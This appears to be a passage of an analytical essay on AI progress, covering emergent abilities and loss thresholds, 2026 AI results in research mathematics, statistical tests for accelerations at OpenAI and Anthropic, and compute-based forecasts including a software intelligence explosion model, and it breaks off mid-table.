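| Relative compute | Error rate per step | Success at 20 steps | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
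| 1,000 | 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 88% | 53% |

Someone who tested the model only on the 100-step task would see almost no gain from the first hundredfold increase in compute and then see an ability appear over the next thousandfold increase, even though nothing special happens to the model in any row.

Such changes are even harder to see in pretraining loss, because it averages over all kinds of text. If one token in a thousand depends on a particular skill, and the model's probability of getting those tokens right rises from 90% to 99%, its average loss falls by only about 0.0001, which is too small to notice on a chart.

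### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores typically stay near the level of random guessing until models reach some critical size, then rise sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sharpness came from the researchers' choice of metric, not from any fundamental change in larger models. In the 20-step example, scores jump if only perfect answers count, but rise gradually if each correct step counts. Multiple-choice tests can hide gradual improvement in the same way. A model might double the probability it gives the right option, from 15% to 30%, and still score nothing because it gives another option 35%.

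Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this explanation. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared each model's pretraining loss with its scores on 12 tests. Models with equal loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or the number of training tokens.

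On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were examination questions and mathematics word problems in both languages, scores were no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. On the examination questions, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model gave the right option. This measure changes smoothly and so should not create a jump, but it also stayed flat until the loss reached the same level.

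Another smooth metric, the Brier score, began to improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. But a model can improve its score without learning anything about the answers. If it picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100%, its average score is 1.5. If it instead gives every option 25%, its score is 0.75. The early improvement therefore doesn't show that the models were already learning to answer the questions.

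This is good evidence that not all thresholds come from the metric. The evidence is weaker for the word problems, because Du and colleagues ran this check only on the examination questions. A word problem takes several steps and is scored only on whether the final answer is exactly right, so a smooth improvement can look abrupt.

An average score can also stay flat while scores on easy and hard questions change. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then improved steadily. The two trends cancelled out for a while, and the average rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began to rise again. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict where the sharp rise would begin and how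 well larger models would do after it.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several other ways of forecasting such jumps. One, PASSUNTIL, has a model attempt a task until it succeeds. If the success rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, an ordinary test still shows zero, but repeated attempts reveal a hundredfold improvement that researchers can extrapolate.

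Researchers now have good reason to think that how a task is scored explains some jumps in ability but not others, and that a finer measure can sometimes show that a jump is coming. They also have a better variable than model size for defining thresholds, which is loss. Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This helps explain results that were puzzling in terms of size, such as LLaMA-13B beating GPT-3 on MMLU with a thirteenth of the parameters. It also means that a developer can cross a threshold with more compute, a better training method or better data, so the crossing alone doesn't show which was responsible.

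The link between loss and ability has limits. Du and colleagues found it when they kept the training text, tokeniser and architecture the same, and the survey reports that it can disappear completely when the test material differs from the training material.

### OpenAI's loss levels

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, applied the same idea to its models in November 2026. He linked GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 to fluent conversation and GPT-4's 0.91 to productive step-by-step reasoning. He wrote that models with losses below 0.8 gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. These losses are far below Du and colleagues' 2.2 because OpenAI measures them on its own code, which is more predictable than ordinary text.

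If a model's loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token, the correct 100-token continuation becomes about three million times as likely (e^15).

Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels.

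### Small gains near the floor

Pachocki also argues that as loss approaches its unknown floor, progress on the chart will seem to slow, but the same fall in loss will correspond to a larger increase in intelligence.

The scaling law supports part of this. The table shows how many times more compute an unchanged method would need to achieve each of three reductions in loss, depending on the floor. It assumes a scaling exponent of 0.1, as in the earlier examples, because OpenAI has not published the exponent for its models.

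| Fall in loss | Floor at 0.3 | Floor at 0.5 | Floor at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 17 | 95 | 750 |
| 0.76 to 0.69 | 5.2 | 23 | 320 |

The fall from 0.76 to 0.69 is slightly smaller than the fall from 0.99 to 0.91, but it takes about four times as large an increase in compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 32 times as large if the floor is 0.6.

It is less certain that a hard-won fall in loss brings a large leap in ability, though the formula for multi-step tasks gives some reason to expect one. A model that halves its avoidable loss per step can complete tasks twice as long at the same rate of success, so the gain in task length depends on the proportion of avoidable loss removed. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.3 and 44% if the floor is 0.6.

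But this assumes that the remaining avoidable loss comes from errors in reasoning. Some of it may come from not knowing how OpenAI's programmers name their variables, and a model that learned those habits would get closer to the floor without becoming noticeably more intelligent. If the floor is as high as 0.65, loss will soon be of little use for comparing models, because the differences will be too small to measure reliably.

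### The 2026 results in mathematics

The strongest evidence that an ability arrived suddenly comes from mathematics. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in an interview that models "have not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". Alberto, in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, quotes him as saying they were at about the level of a contest problem, and notes that this was out of date four months later. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

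In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and solve special cases of another 27%. One paper shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Before that, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region that narrows to nothing.

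On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the full Riemann hypothesis. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that AI would probably need until 2050 to do this, according to Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had fallen. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so the pace was 16 times the old record. Nor had the models merely searched for counterexamples, as one might expect of a fast and patient machine. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

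### How sudden was it?

A list of open problems exaggerates how sudden the change was. It contains only problems that people have tried and failed to solve, so a model slightly worse than the best mathematicians scores close to zero, as does a much worse one. Once models pass that level, they can work through a backlog that has built up over decades. The count of 32 therefore depends on the size of the backlog as well as the models' ability, and the pace cannot last long, since at most 68 of the 100 problems remain.

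Tests that allow intermediate scores show more of the gradual improvement. Most of the early successes were modest. In February 2026, Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported that AI had helped with around 100 of Erdős's problems, at first by finding existing solutions in the literature, and had constructed original proofs in at least two cases. Such lists shrink partly because people rediscover old solutions, even without much help from AI. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that a website devoted to Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier. In June 2026, the best model answered six or seven of ten research-level questions correctly, according to Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026). Progress from contest problems to the October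 papers therefore came in several closely spaced stages rather than a single leap.

The ability is also patchy. OpenAI's model solved 372 of the about 4,000 problems it was given, or 9%. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave models 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000, so budget doesn't obviously explain the difference. But the two success rates aren't directly comparable, because Bloom chose the 68 problems partly for their difficulty and the October results came from a different model.

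### New results from familiar techniques

Many of the proofs combine known techniques in unexpected ways. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick from a few of his papers, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer says could hardly be further apart. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. The paper on the zeta function likewise describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

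Other proofs used an approach that people had missed. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every equation built from additions and multiplications whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They could not extend this result to fractions, because the obvious approach required a definition of the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody found one of the right form. The model's proof does not use such a definition.

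The results are still impressive, since human mathematicians also rely on a few favourite tricks, as Sauer points out. But if a proof consists of familiar steps in a new order, the model may have become better at finding and checking long combinations of steps without learning any step that earlier models lacked. The multi-step arithmetic would then apply, and gradual improvement in each step could take a model from solving no open problems to solving hundreds.

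In at least one case, a person supplied part of the ability. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach for work on the Riemann hypothesis and steered it towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he could not yet fully explain.

### Was the loss level responsible?

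Pachocki's strongest evidence is that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Since OpenAI was already running this kind of test, the results didn't appear just because the company started testing. But OpenAI does not say that the earlier and later models had the same post-training or spent as long on each problem. As thezvi points out, a correlation is weak evidence when everything about the models is improving at once.

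The earlier history also counts against a simple link between loss and mathematical ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, yet in the almost three years between them, leading models went from multiplying unreliably to solving contest problems, helped greatly by reinforcement learning. Some of the later gain may also have come from reinforcement learning. Perhaps a lower loss made reinforcement learning more productive, in which case neither the lower loss nor reinforcement learning would have been enough alone.

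OpenAI's use of code as the test text adds another complication, because a developer could lower the loss on code by training on more of it, without making the model any better at number theory. Pachocki warns that code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on.

He also named the levels after the fact. Any number that falls over the years will pass through some value at about the time each new ability appears, so listing the pairs afterwards proves little. His expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is a real forecast, but it doesn't name an ability, so almost any striking new result would seem to confirm it. It would be more convincing to choose tasks that current models almost never complete, measure the models' success rates over many attempts, and publish the rates expected at a loss of 0.70.

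Comparisons between companies could also help show whether a base model's loss largely determines which abilities post-training can bring out. If it does, finished models built on base models with similar losses should be able to reach similar levels in mathematics. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test text and the same tokeniser. That is close to the loss of OpenAI's base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. A large and lasting gap in mathematics between finished models built on these two would mean that something else matters as much. Claude models have also reached research mathematics, but their losses are not comparable with OpenAI's.

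Kaplan opposes using loss alone as a limit on development, but calls it an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. This is consistent with the points above, since loss can be a good guide to a base model's general strength even if it poorly predicts when a particular ability becomes useful.

### Surprise is not a change of method

Whether people foresaw an ability is a separate question from whether it required a new method. GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt surprised many researchers, but its design was largely that of GPT-2 on a much larger scale. Training a language model to use a calculator was a new method, but anyone could have predicted that it would improve the model's arithmetic. Calling research mathematics emergent is therefore a claim about whether people could forecast it, and does not show that OpenAI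 had found a different way for models to learn.

Whether the gain is quantitative or qualitative depends on how much compute the older method would have needed. Based on the table of compute multiples, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 through pretraining would take roughly 17 to 750 times GPT-4's compute of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or between 3 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

The lower figure is within reach of the largest current runs, so the gain would be quantitative. The upper figure exceeds even the roughly 10^28 that the largest runs might reach by 2030, so the gain would be qualitative for now. The scaling exponent matters just as much. With the value of 0.154 that Gundlach and colleagues cite, instead of 0.1, the estimate for a floor of 0.5 drops from 95 times the compute to 19 times. Present evidence doesn't settle whether the same fall in loss is a quantitative or a qualitative gain.

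## Whether the pace of progress has changed

Researchers have reported that scores on public benchmarks began to rise faster in 2024, that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025, and that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since February 2026. Progress can speed up because developers get more out of existing sources of improvement or because a new source starts to contribute. A new source may give one large boost and then run out.

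### How to detect a break in a trend

The usual method is to fit two straight lines that meet:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the score or loss of a model released at date t. The slope is b before the break date τ and b + c after it. If c is zero, the formula describes a single straight line.

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because it has two more adjustable numbers. It would usually fit a little better even if the pace had not changed, since the fitting procedure picks the date that makes the bend look largest. Statisticians therefore require a clear improvement. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for this, a bend in a series of 13 models has to cut the squared error by about a third. A more direct test is to fit each curve to the early models only and see how well it predicts the later ones.

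Slopes are uncertain when there are few models. Suppose six models come out at even intervals and their scores scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of two points. The slope then has a standard error of 2.4 points a year if the models span a year, and 4.8 if they span six months. A recent acceleration is the hardest kind to measure because the data on it always cover a short period.

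According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled every seven months. It also noted, based on six models, that the length might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. Later models supported this faster pace, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

The next apparent speed-up is less certain. GPT-5 could complete three-hour tasks in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks in February 2026, which is a doubling every three months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from six weeks to eight months. Lee reports that METR's staff stress how noisy the measurement is. The result also depends on how reliable a model has to be. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend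 for tasks it completes half the time, but on the trend or just below it for tasks it completes 80% of the time.

### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and it dates the speedup to April 2024. It also found that the task lengths measured by METR grew 40% faster from October 2024.

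The earlier slope depends on only four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which set all the records in Epoch AI's table of scores between March 2022 and April 2024. The record rose by about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, and by about 17 points a year from then until November 2025, which is roughly a fourfold acceleration if the listed scores are accurate. However, GPT-3.5's score of 119 has an uncertainty interval from 104 to 122. If its true score was 104, the earlier pace was 11 points a year and the acceleration was only 1.5-fold. Epoch AI's own estimate lies between these two estimates of the acceleration.

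Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a more thorough test using four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They first fitted the curves to the early models and predicted scores for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They also removed parts of the data to see whether a different curve would then have performed best.

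On three of the four measures, the single straight line fit the data clearly worse than curves that allow for acceleration. The best fit was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data show that progress sped up but not the shape of the acceleration.

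Only WeirdML showed no sign of a break. It gives models just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like that. However, the index has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed.

The April date comes before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the method may explain the gap. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it cannot show a sudden jump. If scores rise suddenly in September, the best-fitting bend comes some months earlier. Fitting separate lines for reasoning models avoids this problem.

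The 2024 break is therefore good evidence of a new source of progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the extra speed must have come mostly from later stages of training and from longer answers. Epoch AI cautions that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so we cannot use the break to separate their effects. The three measures that show faster progress also consist largely of programming and mathematics and share many strengths and weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three unrelated tests would be.

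### Anthropic since October 2025

In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, the researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute in many areas, and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews.

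Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the estimate depends on models that outsiders cannot test. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders also cannot easily check the scores against public ones. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary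 of Anthropic's method, explains that the internal index uses hundreds of mostly private benchmarks and has few links to the public scale.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different selections of models. One description that fits well is a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump with no change in slope does not fit. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased entries are other versions of models Anthropic has released, because they share the same dates. If so, they add little independent evidence.

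The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline, and METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. dprkay reads the recent slope as 29 points a year, which puts the earlier slope at about 15. If 20 points a year had been normal, the speed-up would be slightly less than 1.5-fold. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

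### What sped Anthropic up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but is very uncertain about this estimate. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without that use of AI it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

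The public argument for this mostly works by ruling out other explanations. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that any of them could have sustained it for so long. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later.

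Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

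Staff estimates are the most dramatic evidence left in the public version, and the least reliable. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up employees does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. The 12-fold estimate could still be consistent with a twofold speedup overall. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long.

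OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. These increases make METR's explanation more plausible, since AI is doing a growing share of the work, but they don't show how much better the resulting models are.

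Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that part of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, as reinforcement learning let researchers make more progress with the same effort. The less AI contributed to the acceleration, the more productive research effort must have become for other reasons.

If METR is right, the change is that AI agents do more of the research work, while the improvements may be of a familiar kind. Agents that write code and run experiments can find better data mixtures and training settings sooner, without changing how the finished model learns. It is unclear from the public report whether Anthropic's recent advances were of this kind.

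### One acceleration for each laboratory

The blogger nostalgebraist instead proposes that each laboratory sped up once, when it scaled up reinforcement learning. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration would naturally come to an end, and AI research assistants need not have caused it.

Epoch AI's scores can be used to check roughly whether the pace changed up to the end of 2025. The table shows each laboratory's pace before its first strong reasoning model, the jump in score with that model, and the pace afterwards. The jumps are measured from GPT-4o to o1, from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from Gemini 2.0 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

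| Laboratory | Earlier pace, points a year | Jump | Later pace, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 13 points in 4 months | 10 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 8 points in 4 months | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 9 points in 2 months | 16 |

Every laboratory's scores jumped, but at different times. After its jump, Anthropic improved at almost exactly its earlier pace, as nostalgebraist's account would suggest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved faster after their jumps than before, which fits that account only if they kept scaling up reinforcement learning. The intervals around the individual scores are 4 to nearly 20 points wide, so the jumps are better established than the rates of improvement before and after them.

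But the acceleration METR found began in October 2025, eight months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. nostalgebraist's account can explain it only if Anthropic turned reinforcement learning from a modest addition into a large part of training at about that time. METR's finding about compute does not rule this out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total grows no faster than before. METR had compute figures for separate areas of training and could have looked for such a shift, but the public version does not show whether one happened.

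A shift like this can only happen once. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% of training compute to 50%, its share grows 50-fold and can then at most double. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower progress for this reason once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the budget. A speed-up from AI research assistants would not have the same limit, so the two accounts should predict different rates of progress as the division of training budgets settles.

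### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

The third break concerns pretraining, where reinforcement learning plays no direct part. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out code. They fitted a line that bends in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss on this line falls by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier pace, getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

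The steep part includes only a few models, because the decline begins with GPT-5.3. The 13 models also may not come from 13 separate pretraining runs, since OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o. Still, the drop is much too large to be ordinary scatter.

The table uses a scaling law to estimate how fast effective compute would have to grow each year to produce the two slopes. It starts from a loss of 0.90 and assumes a scaling exponent of 0.1. The true exponent and the true floor on the loss are unknown.

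| Assumed floor | Yearly growth at the earlier slope | Yearly growth at the 2026 slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 140-fold |
| 0.6 | 2.1-fold | 1,500-fold |

In the first column of results, the losses of OpenAI's models fell as if effective compute had barely doubled, although the compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, even before counting better methods. This is probably because OpenAI used much of its progress to make models cheaper, as it probably did with GPT-5. The slow trend up to 2025 therefore reflects what OpenAI chose to release as well as what it could have trained.

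This suggests that part of the break comes from earlier work whose effects were delayed and then appeared all at once. If OpenAI improved its methods and bought chips for years while releasing fairly small models, the first large models built with those methods and chips would show several years of progress in a few months. This is compatible with OpenAI's own explanation. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

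If only the strongest base models are compared, the rate of improvement rose about 1.7-fold rather than sevenfold. Loss fell by 0.114 from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or 0.039 a year. It fell by another 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or about 0.066 a year. The second fall required a larger proportional increase in effective compute than the first, so the underlying acceleration is probably greater than 1.7-fold. Assuming a loss floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.1, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in the first period and about 8-fold a year in the second.

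However, thezvi notes that GPT-5.5 was still close to GPT-4.5, so nearly all of the second fall came in 2026. Either a backlog or a breakthrough in pretraining would produce this pattern, and outsiders can't tell which it was without knowing each model's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The gain could be ordinary scaling if compute rose a hundredfold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but if it rose only fivefold, OpenAI must have found much better methods or data.

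Either way, the models improved at predicting text, which base models have always learned to do. Current evidence suggests that progress is faster but comes from the same source as before, though some of the methods behind it may be new.

### Whether the losses are comparable

Two concerns about OpenAI's figures could affect the estimated size of the break. The first is that the tokeniser changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. If a new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as before has a loss about 5% higher, because each token carries more information. GPT-4's loss, for example, would rise from 0.91 to 0.96.

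thezvi mentions the worry that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If it does not, the nearly equal losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o hide real progress. A 5% correction would add roughly 0.013 a year to the earlier slope, and the break would shrink from a factor of seven to between four and five. It would not remove the fall in 2026, as long as OpenAI kept the same tokeniser after GPT-4o.

The second concern is the small amount of test text. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. Random error alone is unlikely to explain the shape, because every model is tested on the same text and differences in its difficulty largely cancel out. If the gap between two models varied from token to token with a standard deviation of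 0.5, a sample of 100,000 independent tokens would measure the average gap to within about 0.002. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the real error is larger, but it would have to be dozens of times larger to explain a fall of more than 0.1.

A systematic error is easier to imagine, because a small sample of one company's code may rely heavily on a few programming libraries and habits, and these may be more common in the training data of newer models. Repeating the measurement on ordinary prose and on code from other companies would show whether the break is general.

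Comparing laboratories is harder still. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, whose company used OpenAI's test set and tokeniser for its own MAI-2 Base, proposes bits per byte as a common unit:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

At an average of four bytes per token, for instance, a loss of 0.82 is about 0.30 bits per byte. Converting to bits per byte removes the effect of the tokeniser, but laboratories would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. Even then, a model whose training data resembled the test would have an advantage. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026) ruled out comparing the losses of their own models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

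### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan's charts show loss falling over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies' loss levels cannot be compared, but the shapes of the curves can be informative. Claude's loss stayed flat from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, had a period in which its models became much more capable with almost no change in loss. This supports the view that the 2024 acceleration came from post-training across the industry.

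According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, or at most about five times as much compute as GPT-4. Improvements in methods and data must therefore account for much of the difference between these models and GPT-4. This fits METR's finding that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. But Kaplan's "most" may leave out Anthropic's largest models, and his figure does not cover the compute spent on experiments or on generating training data.

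So far, neither of the later breaks is obvious in the public version of the ECI. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year, compared with about 14 for the best reasoning models between o1-mini and GPT-5. Some delay is expected, because Anthropic's fastest recent gains are in models that it has not released. If METR's estimate is right, the public index should rise faster when models of that strength come out.

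## What the measurements mean for forecasts

Forecasters project effective compute by multiplying the yearly efficiency gain by the yearly growth in training compute and compounding the result over the years ahead. For example, *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* multiplies compute growth of 5 times a year by an efficiency gain of 3 times a year to get 15, then multiplies by another 3 for post-training to get about 45 times a year.

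### How far the projections diverge

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows 4.5-fold a year. The table combines this with two estimates of the yearly efficiency gain: 3-fold, Ho and colleagues' central estimate for pretraining, and 10-fold, Ho's later best guess for all stages of training.

| Years ahead | Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute at 3-fold | Growth in effective compute at 10-fold |
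|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 20 | 180 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 91 | 2,500 | 91,000 |
| 4 | 410 | 33,000 | 4.1 million |

After four years, the two projections differ by a factor of about 120, which is as large as the growth in training compute that some forecasters expect by 2030.

The forecasts of what models will be able to do differ much less. Capability scores rose at a known pace in the past, whatever the efficiency gain was. A forecaster who assumes a faster gain must therefore assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute improved scores by less. If these trends continue, that forecaster will predict the same scores as one who assumes a slower gain.

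If growth in compute slows, forecasts depend on whether efficiency keeps rising at the same rate. On a logarithmic scale, better methods and data supply 42% of the growth in effective compute if efficiency rises 3-fold a year, and 60% if it rises 10-fold. If developers stopped adding compute and efficiency kept rising as before, progress would continue at 42% or 60% of its former pace. But Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the measured efficiency gain came from using a few methods at ever larger scale, in which case slower growth in compute would slow the efficiency gain as well.

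The same arithmetic shows how long a legal limit on training compute would remain effective. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency rises threefold a year, after five years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would previously have taken 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the compute of the largest current runs. Forethought estimates that with constant compute, efficiency would double only every 13 months. It would then rise about 25-fold in five years, and the limit would restrict developers much more.

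### When research speeds itself up

A longer forecast also has to allow for changes in the efficiency gain, because AI systems now do part of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how a feedback loop could arise without new chips. Better software makes AI systems more capable on existing hardware, and those systems then find further improvements. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people.

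In the usual model, the outcome depends on the returns to software research, r. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much new research as the last, but the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so the doublings arrive at a steady pace. If r is above 1, the speed of research grows faster than the amount needed, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

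| r | Growth in cumulative research needed to double efficiency | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 2 | 8 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4-fold | 1.19 | 12 months |
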